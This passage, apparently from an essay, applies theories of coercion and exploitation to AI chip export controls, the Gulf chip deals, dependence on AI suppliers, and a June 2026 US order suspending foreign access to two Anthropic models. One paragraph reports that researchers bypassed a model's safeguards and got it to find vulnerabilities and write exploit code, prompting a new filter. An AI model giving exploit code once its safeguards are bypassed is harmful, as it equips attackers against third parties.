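Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state could fail both of these tests. The state introduces new controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offers to ease them in exchange for agreements that include some benefit sharing but mainly preserve its own lead. In the worked example, a country at 107 loses access and falls to 100, then signs an agreement that raises it to 104. The supplier can announce that the recipient gained 4, but this is true only when measured from after the controls took effect.

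Zimmerman discusses a dictator who abolishes all civil liberties and then hands them back one at a time, as rewards for doing disagreeable tasks. Each reward counts as an offer if it is compared with the day before, but the dictator created the need for it.

A control that began for good reasons is harder to judge. Prosecutor A also trades away a justified charge, and Zimmerman does not think he coerces anyone. But A receives evidence against other traffickers, which serves the purpose of the prosecution. If he dropped the charge because the defendant agreed to paint his house, we would doubt that he had ever needed to bring it, or think he had traded away something that wasn't his to trade.

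A supplying government could reply that a concession can compensate it for risk. If easing a control exposes it to an expected loss of 3, a concession worth 3 leaves it no worse off, so accepting the concession doesn't necessarily mean it lied about the danger. This is a good reply when the supplier bears the whole risk, but it fails when other people share that risk, because a trade concession to Washington doesn't compensate a hospital in a third country that someone attacks using the diverted chips.

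A control imposed for security may later be kept for leverage. Once a supplier is willing to lift it for an unrelated concession, the recipient stays shut out because it refuses the concession, and the danger no longer explains its exclusion. Like the slave owner who did not do the original enslaving, a supplier that keeps a control for leverage is preventing something better, whatever its original reasons. Saif Khan, a former Biden official, raised this worry about a broader draft rule that the Trump administration withdrew in March 2026. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) quotes him as saying that the rule's scope suggested "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security".

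Malaysia may become a test of this. Its prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament on 1 December that the US wanted chips that American companies make in Malaysia to go only to the United States. He accepted that condition but refused to stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). He said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor industry. He did not say that Washington had offered to relax the November licence requirement in return, so this does not yet match the scenario that Dennis and colleagues describe.

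On 6 December Anwar said that the two countries were still negotiating, and that a common position among Southeast Asian states would strengthen their case (The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026)). Nash's solution shows why it might. If a joint refusal would lower the supplier's no-deal result from 0 to −2, the price falls from 6 to 5 and the recipient ends at 105. If the US later drops the licence requirement for countries that have improved their inspections, that will support its stated reason, but the charge of coercion will be much harder to answer if it drops the requirement for a country that has only signed a trade deal.

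## Unfair terms in deals that benefit both sides

On Zimmerman's island, the owner of the second factory exploits Q without coercing him. A supplier that has threatened no one and blocked no rival can also be accused of exploitation. It can reply that the recipient agreed to the deal, gained from it, and would have been worse off if the supplier had never made an offer.

### Exploitation without coercion

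Exploiting someone here means taking unfair advantage of them for your own benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a stranger who charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for water. The hiker would otherwise die of thirst, so she gains from the deal, but less than she would from a fair one. Similarly, a recipient that pays 9 for AI ends at 101, which is 1 more than with no deal but 6 less than at the open-market price.

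An exploiter must also gain something from the people it exploits. A supplier that refuses to sell to a country out of contempt for its people may wrong them more seriously than one that overcharges them, but it does not exploit them, because it gains nothing from them.

Coercion and exploitation can each occur without the other. Vrousalis (2017) points out in *Exploitation* that a robber with a gun coerces his victim but does not exploit him just by robbing him. For the opposite case, he discusses John Roemer's example of two people, A and B, who each own land that supports them comfortably without work. A's land would yield far more if someone worked it, so A offers B the job, pays him somewhat more than he has now, and keeps most of the crop without working. B could easily refuse, but Roemer thinks A still exploits him. If Roemer is right, even a recipient with an acceptable alternative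 can complain of exploitation.

One side can take much more than half of the gains from a deal without treating the other unfairly. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets $999,000 of the gains and the seller gets about $1,000, but she isn't exploiting him. Similarly, a supplier whose model designs a life-saving drug could charge a ruinous price for it and still leave the patients with most of the benefit.

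### Four accounts of the unfairness

Alan Wertheimer compares the actual price with what the good would sell for in a competitive market, where neither side takes special advantage of the other's ignorance or predicament. John Locke had a similar idea in 1661. He thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sells for 100. But he also thought a merchant could justly charge more for corn in a port close to famine than in one with plenty, provided the buyers could afford it, because the higher price was the market price there.

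The corn merchant's case matters for AI because chips are often scarce. If many countries bid against each other for too few chips, the competitive price could rise to 9 without anyone abusing power. On Wertheimer's account, a recipient that paid 9 would not be exploited, even though it would keep only 1 of the 8 units of gain.

Vrousalis thinks an above-market price isn't enough for exploitation either. He says Senegal would not be exploiting Canadian tourists if it used tariffs to keep its prices above competitive levels. This is plausible, though someone who agrees with Wertheimer could say that Senegal would be taking a small unfair advantage of people who would hardly notice.

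Mikhail Valdman explains the tourist case more neatly, by the fact that the tourists can go elsewhere. In *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation*, he argues that we must not extract excessive benefits from people who cannot reasonably refuse our offers. Both conditions must hold, so a seller does not wrong a buyer by charging a high price if the buyer can comfortably walk away, or by making a modest profit if the buyer is desperate. The account still needs a measure of excessive benefit, and the competitive price is an obvious candidate. Valdman's account also implies that B, who could live well on his own land, has no complaint against A.

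Ruth Sample argues that exploitation is a failure of respect. In her view, we should treat someone's unmet needs as a reason to help, but an exploiter treats them as a chance to make money. She argues that profiting from an injustice someone has suffered also fails to respect them.

This account fits the poorest recipients well, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises several difficulties. Two very poor people can trade fairly even though neither can meet the other's needs, and one rich person can buy another's yacht at an unfairly low price even though both have all they need. It is also hard to say what a single buyer owes. Someone who buys an apple surely doesn't have to pay the seller enough to live on for a year, and whether the seller earns enough to live on that day depends on how many other apples she sells. A country's ability to feed its people and provide medical care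 similarly depends on harvests, taxes and other suppliers.

Another problem is moral hazard, where protection against a risk encourages people to take it. If suppliers had to charge a government less whenever its people were in need, the government would have less reason to prevent that need. This is a fair objection to discounts for reckless governments, but the people who go without medicine are usually not the ones who took the risk.

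Vrousalis thinks the wrong lies in how power is used. In his main example, A finds B in a pit and could easily get her out, but will do so only if she pays a million euros or signs a sweatshop contract. A makes his power over B her reason for acting, which Vrousalis calls domination, and he enriches himself by it. Other writers use "domination" for being subject to such power, whether or not anyone uses it. A good doctor also has power over her patients, but she uses it to help them act for the sake of their health.

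On this view, a fair price can be exploitative if it leaves the recipient at the supplier's mercy, and an unfair price is not necessarily exploitative. Richard Arneson objects that a hungry person is in some sense vulnerable to anyone with a sandwich to sell, yet selling her one at an ordinary price seems fine. Vrousalis can answer that someone with ten sandwich shops to choose from is at nobody's mercy. The objection is harder to answer if there is only one shop and it charges what competing shops would have charged. Most of us would probably say that the shopkeeper could have exploited his customers and chose not to.

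### Prices of 3, 6 and 9

Suppose the recipient needs an income of 102 to feed, treat and educate its people. Its only supplier has costs of 2, and the open-market price would be 3. A price of 6 would divide the gains equally, and Nash's solution also predicts that price when the recipient has no other source.

| Price | Recipient's final income | Supplier's gain | Wertheimer | Valdman | Sample | Vrousalis |
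|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 107 | 1 | Fair | No excessive gain | Needs met | Exploitative only if the supplier uses its power to get agreement |
| 6 | 104 | 4 | Exploitative | Exploitative if a gain of 4 is excessive | Needs met, so exploitative only if the supplier profits from an injustice | Probably exploitative |
| 9 | 101 | 7 | Exploitative | Exploitative | Exploitative, since the recipient falls 1 short | Exploitative |

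All four accounts condemn the price of 9, but for different reasons, so their verdicts could differ if the facts changed. If the recipient needed only 80, Valdman would not object to any of the three prices, and Sample would object only if the supplier was profiting from an injustice. Wertheimer's verdicts would stay the same. Vrousalis's verdict would depend on whether a country that can live on 80 is still at the supplier's mercy.

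The table also leaves out how the supplier came to be the only one. Hillel Steiner holds that A exploits B only if a prior injustice lets A gain more, and B less, than they otherwise would. On his view, a price of 6 could be exploitative if someone had wrongfully driven out the recipient's other supplier, but not if there had never been one. Matt Zwolinski replies that it is exploitative to demand everything a badly prepared traveller owns in return for rescuing her from the desert, even though nobody treated her unjustly beforehand. He adds that a builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house after an arson attack profits from an injustice without exploiting anyone. These are good counterexamples to the view that exploitation depends entirely on prior injustice, but such an injustice could still make an unfair price worse.

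Exploiters normally deserve blame, but if any departure from the fair price counts as exploitation, then nearly everyone who buys or sells anything is an exploiter or a victim, and usually nobody can tell which. Ferguson therefore adds a second condition, that the exploiter believes, or ought to have believed, that its gains wrong the other side. A supplier that knows its own costs and has studied what the recipient stands to gain will often meet this condition, but one that sets a single world price without considering the particular country may not.

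### How people judge exploitation

Philosophers usually test these accounts against their own reactions to examples. Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *What exploitation is*, surveyed roughly 550 professional philosophers and 1,500 members of the public. Participants read short scenarios about people making, buying and selling mugs, and rated each from 0 ("not at all exploitative") to 100 ("maximally exploitative"). They gave more than 23,000 ratings in total.

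*How Do Philosophers Understand Exploitation?* (Ferguson, 2022), a public registration, describes the design of a study with 31 scenarios. Each person was shown 10, starting with two controls that everyone saw. Philosophers could choose to read 10 more. The scenarios varied mainly in whether one side gained more than the other and whether it used power over the other. Some also mentioned bad luck, unmet basic needs, an earlier injustice or a disrespectful attitude.

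When both sides gained equally and neither had special power, the vast majority of respondents chose "not at all exploitative". Exploitation ratings rose if one side gained more, and also if it had a monopoly. Together, these raised ratings by more than the sum of their separate effects. An injustice behind the power made a scenario seem especially exploitative, while bad luck and disrespectful attitudes had much weaker effects. Philosophers and the public largely agreed, though philosophers gave slightly more weight to power and the public slightly more to unequal outcomes.

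The results suggest that neither Wertheimer nor Vrousalis fully describes what people mean by "exploitative". A price of 9 from a monopolist should strike most people as much worse than the same price in a crowded market or a price of 3 from a monopolist. The effect of injustice partly supports Steiner's view, although people also called scenarios exploitative when no injustice was involved.

Jacobin's *The Left and Right Share a Moral Theory of Exploitation* (2026) adds that participants on the left and right agreed about what exploitation is. It argues that this vindicates the left's view that exploitation involves an unjust use of power to gain at someone else's expense. But a defender of free markets could accept that definition and still deny that a company with a popular product is using power unjustly.

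The public respondents were mainly in Britain and the United States, so the survey is weak evidence of opinion in the countries that would receive AI. Respondents also rated how exploitative a mug sale was, but were not asked whether the seller should have made no offer at all. People can agree on the first question without knowing how to answer the second.

### The nonworseness argument

The best defence of a supplier that charges 9 does not deny that the price is unfair. It compares the sale with no sale:

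1. The supplier may permissibly refuse to deal with the recipient.
2. A deal at 9 is better for both sides than no deal. Both consent to it, and it harms nobody else.
3. If a deal meets these conditions, making it cannot be morally worse than refusing.
4. So the deal at 9 is not morally worse than refusing.
5. If the deal were wrong and refusing were permissible, the deal would be morally worse than refusing.
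6. So the deal at 9 is not wrong.

Wertheimer called the third step the nonworseness claim. He did not accept it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most theorists of exploitation are sceptical of it. But it is hard to say what is wrong with it. After a hurricane, we are inclined to blame a man who drives into town and sells generators at several times the usual price. We do not usually blame his neighbour who owns generators and stays at home, although the people in town would prefer the seller.

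The nonworseness claim isn't obviously neutral between moral theories, though David Faraci notes in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* that defenders of sweatshops present it that way. People who think only welfare and consent matter will naturally accept it, but those who also value fairness have been given no reason to agree that mutual benefit and consent always outweigh an unfair price.

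### If refusing is also wrong

The argument fails at the first step if the supplier was never morally free to refuse. Horton makes this objection in *The Exploitation Problem* (2019). In his example, as described in Muñoz's *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, Bob needs $1,000 for an operation to save his sight. You offer him the money if he works in your sweatshop for 100 days, 16 hours a day. His labour is worth much more to you than $1,000, so you could offer him shorter hours and decent conditions and still break even. Horton thinks it is wrong to let someone suffer a significant harm if you could prevent it without making anyone worse off or violating a moral constraint. Keeping your money and exploiting Bob would therefore both be wrong, although keeping the money would be worse.

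In the worked example, the supplier breaks even at a price of 2, which leaves the recipient with 108. If people will die because their country has only 100, a supplier that could prevent this at no cost must not refuse. Charging 9 and refusing are then both wrong, and the supplier can't defend charging 9 by pointing out that refusing is worse.

Horton's reply doesn't cover every unfair deal. A country that lives well on 100, for example, would suffer no significant harm without AI. The supplier may also have to recover the cost of developing the model, and then it might not break even at a price below, say, 5. And by this principle, a company that has never thought of entering a poor country may be acting as badly as one that overcharges it, or worse. Some philosophers welcome that conclusion because it puts more scrutiny on firms that do nothing, but it is very demanding.

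Muñoz's main objection is that a break-even deal may not be available. He mentions Hong Kong, where many foreign domestic workers work 15 hours a day, six days a week, and must leave if they lose a job and can't find another employer within two weeks. The government has to weigh economic growth against benefits to migrants, and probably doesn't know which policy would let it break even. A government deciding whether to export chips has much the same problem, because it must compare revenue and goodwill with the risk that someone misuses the chips.

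### Free to refuse, bound to be fair

Many people would rather say that the supplier may refuse to deal, but must be fair if it does. Similarly, nobody has to get a dog, but anyone who does must feed it properly, even if it would have been hungrier on the street. Wertheimer and Sample both understand the duty not to exploit as conditional in this way.

Muñoz defends a view of this kind by rejecting the fifth step of the argument. He borrows another of Horton's cases, in which a building is about to collapse on two children. You can save one or both of them, but the rubble will crush your arms if you do. You may save neither, because nobody has to make such a sacrifice. But if you do make it, it would be wrong to save only one child. Yet saving one is no worse than saving none, so an act can be wrong without being worse than a permissible alternative.

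Muñoz explains this by distinguishing reasons from prerogatives. A reason counts in favour of an act, while a prerogative only makes it permissible, as when someone declines to help because he would lose his arms. You must do something if the reasons for it outweigh the combined reasons and prerogatives for each alternative. You have a prerogative to keep your arms, but not to save one child instead of two, because saving only one spares you nothing.

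He thinks the same explanation covers exploitation. But a supplier that cuts its price from 9 to 3 gives up 6, whereas saving the second child requires no extra sacrifice from you. The supplier could therefore claim a prerogative to charge 9, just as you have one to keep your arms. The natural reply is that a right to avoid sacrifices doesn't include a right to profit from someone's desperation. This seems correct, but it assumes that the profit is unfair, so we still need one of the four accounts to explain why.

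Another challenge is to explain why the recipient's interests would give it a right to a fair price but not a right to a deal, when having no deal is even worse for it than paying an unfair price. One possible answer is that the duty of fairness protects more than income. A recipient that pays 9 ends up with more money than one the supplier ignores, but only the first has someone using its weakness against it. People who doubt that this matters will probably also doubt Vrousalis's account.

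### Judging the policy instead of the deal

A government can accept that one unfair deal is better than none and still forbid unfair deals. Suppose a law caps the price at 3. A sole supplier that would have charged 9 still gains 1 by selling at 3, so it has good reason to keep selling. The recipient then ends up with 107 instead of 101. The nonworseness argument does not count against such a law, because the law changes which deals the supplier will offer.

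The cap may drive the supplier away. If the probability that it stays is *q*, the recipient can expect 100 + 7*q* under the cap, compared with a certain 101 without it, so the cap is better on average if *q* is above one in seven. If the supplier would otherwise have charged 6, leaving the recipient at 104, *q* must be above four in seven. A cap below the supplier's cost of 2 would end the trade, and a cap is useless where competition already keeps the price at 3.

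A policy that is beneficial on average can still leave some countries worse off. If the cap drives suppliers out of some countries, those countries lose a gain of 1 so that others can gain 6. Allen Wood warns that a ban can leave vulnerable people with something worse than exploitation, and he suggests removing the vulnerability instead. For AI, this could mean paying for open-weight models that poorer countries can run themselves, which would limit what any supplier could charge them.

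A supplier's government can cap the prices of its own companies, but nobody can cap what the government itself charges. Recipients could achieve a similar effect by agreeing to refuse any price above 3, but each would be tempted to break the agreement because even a deal at 9 is better than no deal.

### Accepting the conclusion

Some philosophers think that many exploitative deals are not wrong. Ferguson (2024) defends this view in *Exploitation's grounding problem* without relying on the nonworseness claim. He grants that unfair terms are wrong unless something cancels the wrong, but argues that valid consent cancels it. He had an old smartwatch with a fair price of about $75, and thought of selling it to a neighbour for $20 but gave it to her instead. He asks why, if he can waive his claim to a fair price by giving the watch away, he can't also waive it by accepting $20.

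An obvious answer is that a giver wants to make the gift, while someone who accepts an unfair price would take more if she could get it. Ferguson replies that whether a buyer acts wrongly would then depend on the seller's private attitudes, which the buyer may have no way of knowing. This is reasonable in cases like the neighbour and the watch, but less convincing when a finance ministry has spent six months trying to bring a supplier down from 9, because the supplier could hardly have thought the ministry meant the other 6 as a gift.

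Ferguson's conclusion also depends on the consent being valid. Consent is not valid if it results from fraud, from pressure that prevents clear thinking, or from coercion, and he uses a moralised account of coercion like Wertheimer's. If the supplier has a duty to help people in severe need, it coerces their government by threatening to walk away, and the unfair price is therefore wrong. Ferguson admits that this result is awkward, because in the pit case it would be worse for A to leave B to die than to extort money from her. But A's threat is wrong because he must not leave her there.

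Ferguson would say that a price of 9 is unfair but not wrong if the country can live well on 100, knows what it is signing and has no prior claim on the supplier. Many people will accept that more readily than the same verdict on a country without medicines. The Gulf states, which have bought American chips on unusual terms, are much closer to the first country.

### The Gulf chip deals

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the United States announced AI partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In October, press reports said Washington had begun to license sales of Nvidia chips for the UAE after the country made plans for dollar-for-dollar investment in the United States. In November, the Commerce Department allowed G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided both companies met security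 and reporting requirements.

The nonworseness argument doesn't clearly justify the US government's terms, even though these deals seem to have benefited everyone who signed them. The argument assumes that a supplier that refuses a deal stays out of the recipient's affairs. Nvidia would do that if it declined to sell, but the US government blocks someone else's sale when it refuses a licence, so it can't defend its terms by saying that it could have left the UAE alone. The second step of the argument is also in doubt, because other countries could suffer if someone diverted or misused the chips.

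We have to separate the chips from the licence to decide whether the price was fair. A natural benchmark for the chips is what American cloud companies pay Nvidia for the same model, with no government asking them to invest a matching sum. For the licence, Washington could fairly charge the cost of inspections, and perhaps something for the risk it bears. The matching investment is harder to justify on that basis, because a new data centre in Texas doesn't stop anyone from stealing chips in Abu Dhabi.

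A required investment costs the buyer only what it loses compared with investing the money elsewhere. Suppose the UAE buys $1 billion of chips and must also invest $1 billion in American projects for ten years. If it earns 6% a year on them and could have earned 8% elsewhere, it loses $20 million a year. At an interest rate of 8%, that is equivalent to paying about $134 million at the start, or a 13% surcharge on the chips. If it would have made the same investments anyway, as a country with large American holdings might, the condition costs it nothing. If the projects fail and it loses the whole investment, it has in effect paid $2 billion for the chips.

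In the worked example, a 13% surcharge on a price of 3 costs the recipient 0.4 and leaves it with 106.6. A recipient that pays 6 is much worse off. "Dollar for dollar" is therefore probably less harsh than it sounds, but to be sure we would need to know the returns and what the UAE would otherwise have done with the money.

### Can a wealthy recipient be exploited?

On Valdman's account, the UAE has little to complain about, because it could refuse the deal and remain rich. Sample would have no objection based on need. Wertheimer's account does support a complaint, because it treats a surcharge that no competitive market would produce as unfair whoever pays it, just as underpaying a rich man for his yacht is unfair.

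Vrousalis's account is harder to apply. The US can restrict chips from foreign manufacturers as well as American ones, so the UAE has few other places to buy the best chips. But the UAE has capital and energy that American AI companies want, and it can also talk to China, so its position isn't much like that of a person at the bottom of a pit.

The most plausible view is that a rich country can be exploited, but that the wrong is usually less serious than when the country is poor. A rich country's people lose some income but not essential services such as hospitals. Ferguson's argument from consent is also strongest here, because a government with good lawyers and an acceptable alternative is well placed to waive a claim to better terms.

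Much of this changes if a supplier offers the same terms to everyone. In early 2026 the Trump administration drafted a rule that would have extended terms like the UAE's to other countries, but withdrew it in March. The draft's scope made Saif Khan suspect that it was meant to gain leverage over allies. A uniform rule burdens some buyers more than others, even though it can look fairer than a series of private bargains because every buyer faces the same demand.

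Suppose a poorer country also buys $1 billion of chips and has to borrow the matching $1 billion at 12%. If it earns 6% on its American investments, it loses $60 million a year for ten years. Discounted at 12%, those losses equal about $339 million upfront, or a 34% surcharge on the chips. The poorer country therefore pays about two and a half times as much as the UAE to meet the same condition, and it gets no chips if nobody will lend it the money.

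## Dependence and the power to withdraw access

In the worked example so far, a recipient that loses the service goes back to the 100 it had before. Real recipients come to depend on the service as they use it. Hospitals retire their old booking systems, the tax office stops training people to check returns by hand, and local firms build products on the supplier's model. After a few years, a country that bought AI on fair terms may be unable to return to its earlier position. The supplier can then threaten it with a loss that was not possible when they made the deal.

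### How a reward becomes a baseline

In *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971), the political scientist David Baldwin defined a reward as an improvement on what someone expects when another party starts trying to influence them, and a punishment as a loss compared with the same expectation. By these definitions, a $100 bonus is not a reward for someone who expected $200.

On this definition, withholding a reward punishes people only if they were expecting to get it. Suppose an employer traditionally hands out Christmas bonuses. "No bonus for you tomorrow unless you work hard today" is a threat the day before bonuses are due, but the day after, it takes away nothing the worker was counting on. Baldwin wrote that "today's reward may lay the groundwork for tomorrow's threat", since people come to expect what they regularly receive.

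Baldwin also warned against confusing the baseline when an offer is made with the baseline when a later demand is made. Robert Dahl had argued that a large reward can coerce, because once people expect it, they stand to lose it if they don't comply. Baldwin objected that Dahl was measuring from a baseline that the offer itself had created. The same mistake is possible with AI. An offer of access is still an offer, even if the country receiving it will one day depend on it. A demand made five years later is a separate proposal, and we have to judge it against the country's position at that time.

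Another difference between promises and threats is that a promise costs the proposer money when it works, because the proposer has to deliver, while a threat costs money only when it fails. Suppose the supplier wants a vote at the United Nations. It could buy one from a new customer with a discount of 2, which it would then have to give every year. If it instead threatens to cut off a dependent customer, it pays nothing when the customer gives in and loses only its profit of 1 when the customer refuses. Suppliers with dependent customers will therefore find threats tempting.

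Baldwin wanted to explain how people react to pressure, so his baseline is what the recipient actually expects. Failing to meet that expectation isn't enough to show that the recipient has been wronged. A ministry that signed up for a one-year free trial may expect a second year, but the supplier does nothing wrong by ending the trial on the agreed date. The expectation matters more if the supplier encouraged it, for example by advising the ministry to close its old systems.

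### What leaving costs

Suppose the recipient has paid 3 a year for five years and has reorganised around the service. If the supplier cut off access now, the recipient's income would fall to 90. The supplier asks for new terms, and the two sides split the joint gain equally, as in Nash's solution. Together they would have 108 with a deal, but without one the recipient would have 90 and the supplier 0. The joint gain is therefore 18, and each side gets 9. The price rises from 3 to 11, which leaves the recipient with 99.

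That is less than the 100 it had before it bought AI. At the start, no sensible government would have paid 11 for a service that added 10 to its income. Access is now worth 20 to it, but half of that is the damage leaving would do.

The recipient may still have gained overall. Five years at 107 put it 35 ahead, and at a loss of 1 a year, that gain would last 35 years, ignoring interest. A defender of the supplier could therefore apply the nonworseness argument to the whole relationship. But that argument relied on the supplier's freedom not to deal with the recipient at all. Cutting off an established customer leaves it 10 worse off than if it had never dealt with the supplier, and the supplier's freedom to do that without giving the customer time to prepare is much less obvious.

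How long the damage lasts also matters. If the country could rebuild its old systems within a year and return to 100, it would do better to refuse than to give up 11 for more than ten years. Refusing would harm it even less if it could move its hospitals to an open-weight model.

Economists call this the hold-up problem, and it can hurt suppliers too. A government that foresees the price of 11 may decide not to reorganise, and will then buy less AI. An honest supplier would therefore like a way to show that it won't exploit its position later.

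Whether the new price is coercive depends partly on how the dependence arose. A supplier that charged 3 at first so that it could raise the price once the old systems were gone resembles Zimmerman's kidnapper. The comparison is weaker if the supplier urged the recipient to keep a backup and the recipient ignored the advice. Even then, the supplier is threatening to leave the recipient worse off than it was before the supplier's first offer, and a country at 90 may have no reasonable alternative to signing.

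### Highway money and Medicaid

American courts have faced a similar problem, because the federal government pays for many programmes that the states run and attaches conditions to the money. In 1984 Congress decided that states would lose 5% of their federal highway funds if they let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which allowed 19-year-olds to buy weak beer, sued.

In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court accepted that an inducement could be so strong that "pressure turns into compulsion", but held that this one was not. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *South Dakota v. Dole (1987)* notes that the Court didn't suggest what percentage would be too much. The money came to less than half of one percent of South Dakota's budget, by the Court's later reckoning. (Dole also requires that a condition relate to the purpose of the money, which is a separate test.)

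The sums were far larger in *National Federation of Independent Business (NFIB) v. Sebelius* (2012). Medicaid, a health programme for poor people, had long covered particular groups such as children, pregnant women and people with disabilities. The Affordable Care Act required states to extend it to nearly all adults under 65 with incomes up to 133% of the poverty line. The federal government would at first pay the whole cost of covering the newly eligible, and later 90% of it. But a state that declined could lose its existing Medicaid money, which the National Constitution Center puts at roughly 10 to 20% of the average state's revenues. The federal government expected to spend about $3.3 trillion on the existing programme across all states between 2010 and 2019.

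Seven of the nine justices found this coercive. Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan joined that part of Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion (Blackman, 2012, *Instant Analysis*), and the four justices who wanted to strike down the whole Act also found coercion. According to Baker (2013), the Court had never before invalidated an offer of federal funds to the states on this ground.

In the National Constitution Center's account, Roberts gave three reasons. So much money was at stake that the threat was a "gun to the head". The expansion turned a programme for certain groups into something close to a guarantee of health care for the poor. When the states joined Medicaid decades earlier, they could not have foreseen that Congress would make staying in it depend on accepting such a different programme.

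The size of the threatened loss can't be the whole explanation. A state that had never joined Medicaid would have given up just as much by turning it down, but nobody had thought the original offer coercive. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* suggests that Roberts was arguably worried more narrowly about conditions on a new programme that threaten the funding of an existing one. The states had built hospitals, budgets and careers around the existing funding, which had become their baseline, in Baldwin's terms.

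Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Sonia Sotomayor, disagreed. She regarded Medicaid and its expansion as one programme with a constant aim, paying for poor people's health care. Congress had enlarged Medicaid many times before, and the original law reserved its right to alter, amend or repeal any part, so the states had fair warning. They also had no claim to future federal money. Congress could have repealed Medicaid and then offered the states a larger replacement, and she saw no reason to require those two steps. She also doubted that judges could tell when an offer becomes too good to refuse, since a state can always raise its own taxes.

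*States' extraordinary Medicaid challenge* (2012), a blog post written before the ruling, argued that the states were objecting to a requirement to spend federal dollars on their own citizens, which it called "all carrots, and no stick".

Ginsburg's best argument is the one about repeal, and an AI supplier could argue similarly that if it may stop selling altogether, it may ask for something in return for continuing. One answer is that the power to end a programme is different from the power to threaten to end it. Repealing Medicaid would have badly hurt Congress with voters, whereas threatening states with its loss would have done Congress almost no political harm as long as the states gave in. Ginsburg's point about fair warning is harder to assess. Nearly every cloud contract lets the provider change its terms, and if a general clause of that kind were enough, no customer could ever complain.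 A specific warning, such as a date on which the price will rise, gives the customer a real chance to prepare.

The analogy is imperfect because the federal government funds Medicaid by taxing people in every state, so residents of a state that loses its grant still pay for other states' grants. An AI supplier doesn't tax its foreign customers. On the other hand, a tenth of a state's budget is much less than a tenth of its residents' income, while the recipient whose income falls from 107 to 90 loses about 16% of it.

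### The June 2026 suspension

In June 2026 an American order barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, the clearest demonstration so far that access to AI can end overnight. Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both were built on the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

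On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a directive to suspend access by any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. It could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

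The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The trigger was a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit. The company nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often.

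On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 "trusted" American organisations (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026), and on 30 June it lifted the controls. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). He added that his department could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

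Foreign governments reacted with alarm. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos only days before the order, after weeks of negotiation. A European Commission spokesman said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that "it is never a good idea to have one option" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026).

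DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption at the G7 summit that week and the United States refused. President Emmanuel Macron said that France would not buy models from these companies "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". Samsung, SK Telecom and South Korea's national internet security agency lost access to Mythos, which they had received earlier that month. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) quotes a Korean professor who wanted the country to use its strength in chip manufacturing to secure future access.

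Several European politicians called the order a "kill switch". *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) argues that Washington had not aimed it at Europe. The administration reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from all users voluntarily. When it decided to compel the company instead, the only legal tool at hand was export control, which distinguishes Americans from foreigners. This argument is persuasive about the original order, but it explains less well why American organisations got Mythos back first, or why Britain could not have an exemption for its defenders.

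Still, the order demanded nothing of foreign states. France and Korea, for example, could not have restored their access by giving way to Washington. Because they faced no condition, there was no threat to assess and so no coercion, even though they lost access they had expected to keep. Anthropic did have to accept conditions. Foreign customers regained access on terms that Anthropic and the American government settled between themselves, including a promise to report malicious activity to Washington.

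The episode is also weaker evidence of dependence than the reaction to it might suggest. Fable had been out for only three days, so institutions had not reorganized their work around it, and most customers could switch to an older model from the same company. If the same order had covered every Anthropic model after five years of use, it would have done far more harm and given a government leverage to demand concessions.

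### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that something is wrong here even before anyone makes a demand. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that we are unfree whenever someone else can interfere in our choices at will, whether or not they do. A slave with a kind master may spend his whole life doing as he likes, but only because his master lets him. Pettit calls this domination, and has since applied the idea to relations between states.

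Domination can change what people do even when no one makes a threat. A slave learns to keep his master in a good mood. A government that relies on American models might drop a planned tax on American technology companies because it fears losing access, even if nobody in Washington has mentioned the tax. A critic who looks only for coercive proposals will find nothing to object to, because no one has made a proposal.

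The power to stop supplying something is not enough for domination, because every supplier has it. A baker can close his shop tomorrow, and an electrician can decline to come back. If this power were enough, almost everyone we deal with would dominate us, and we could escape it only by making everything ourselves.

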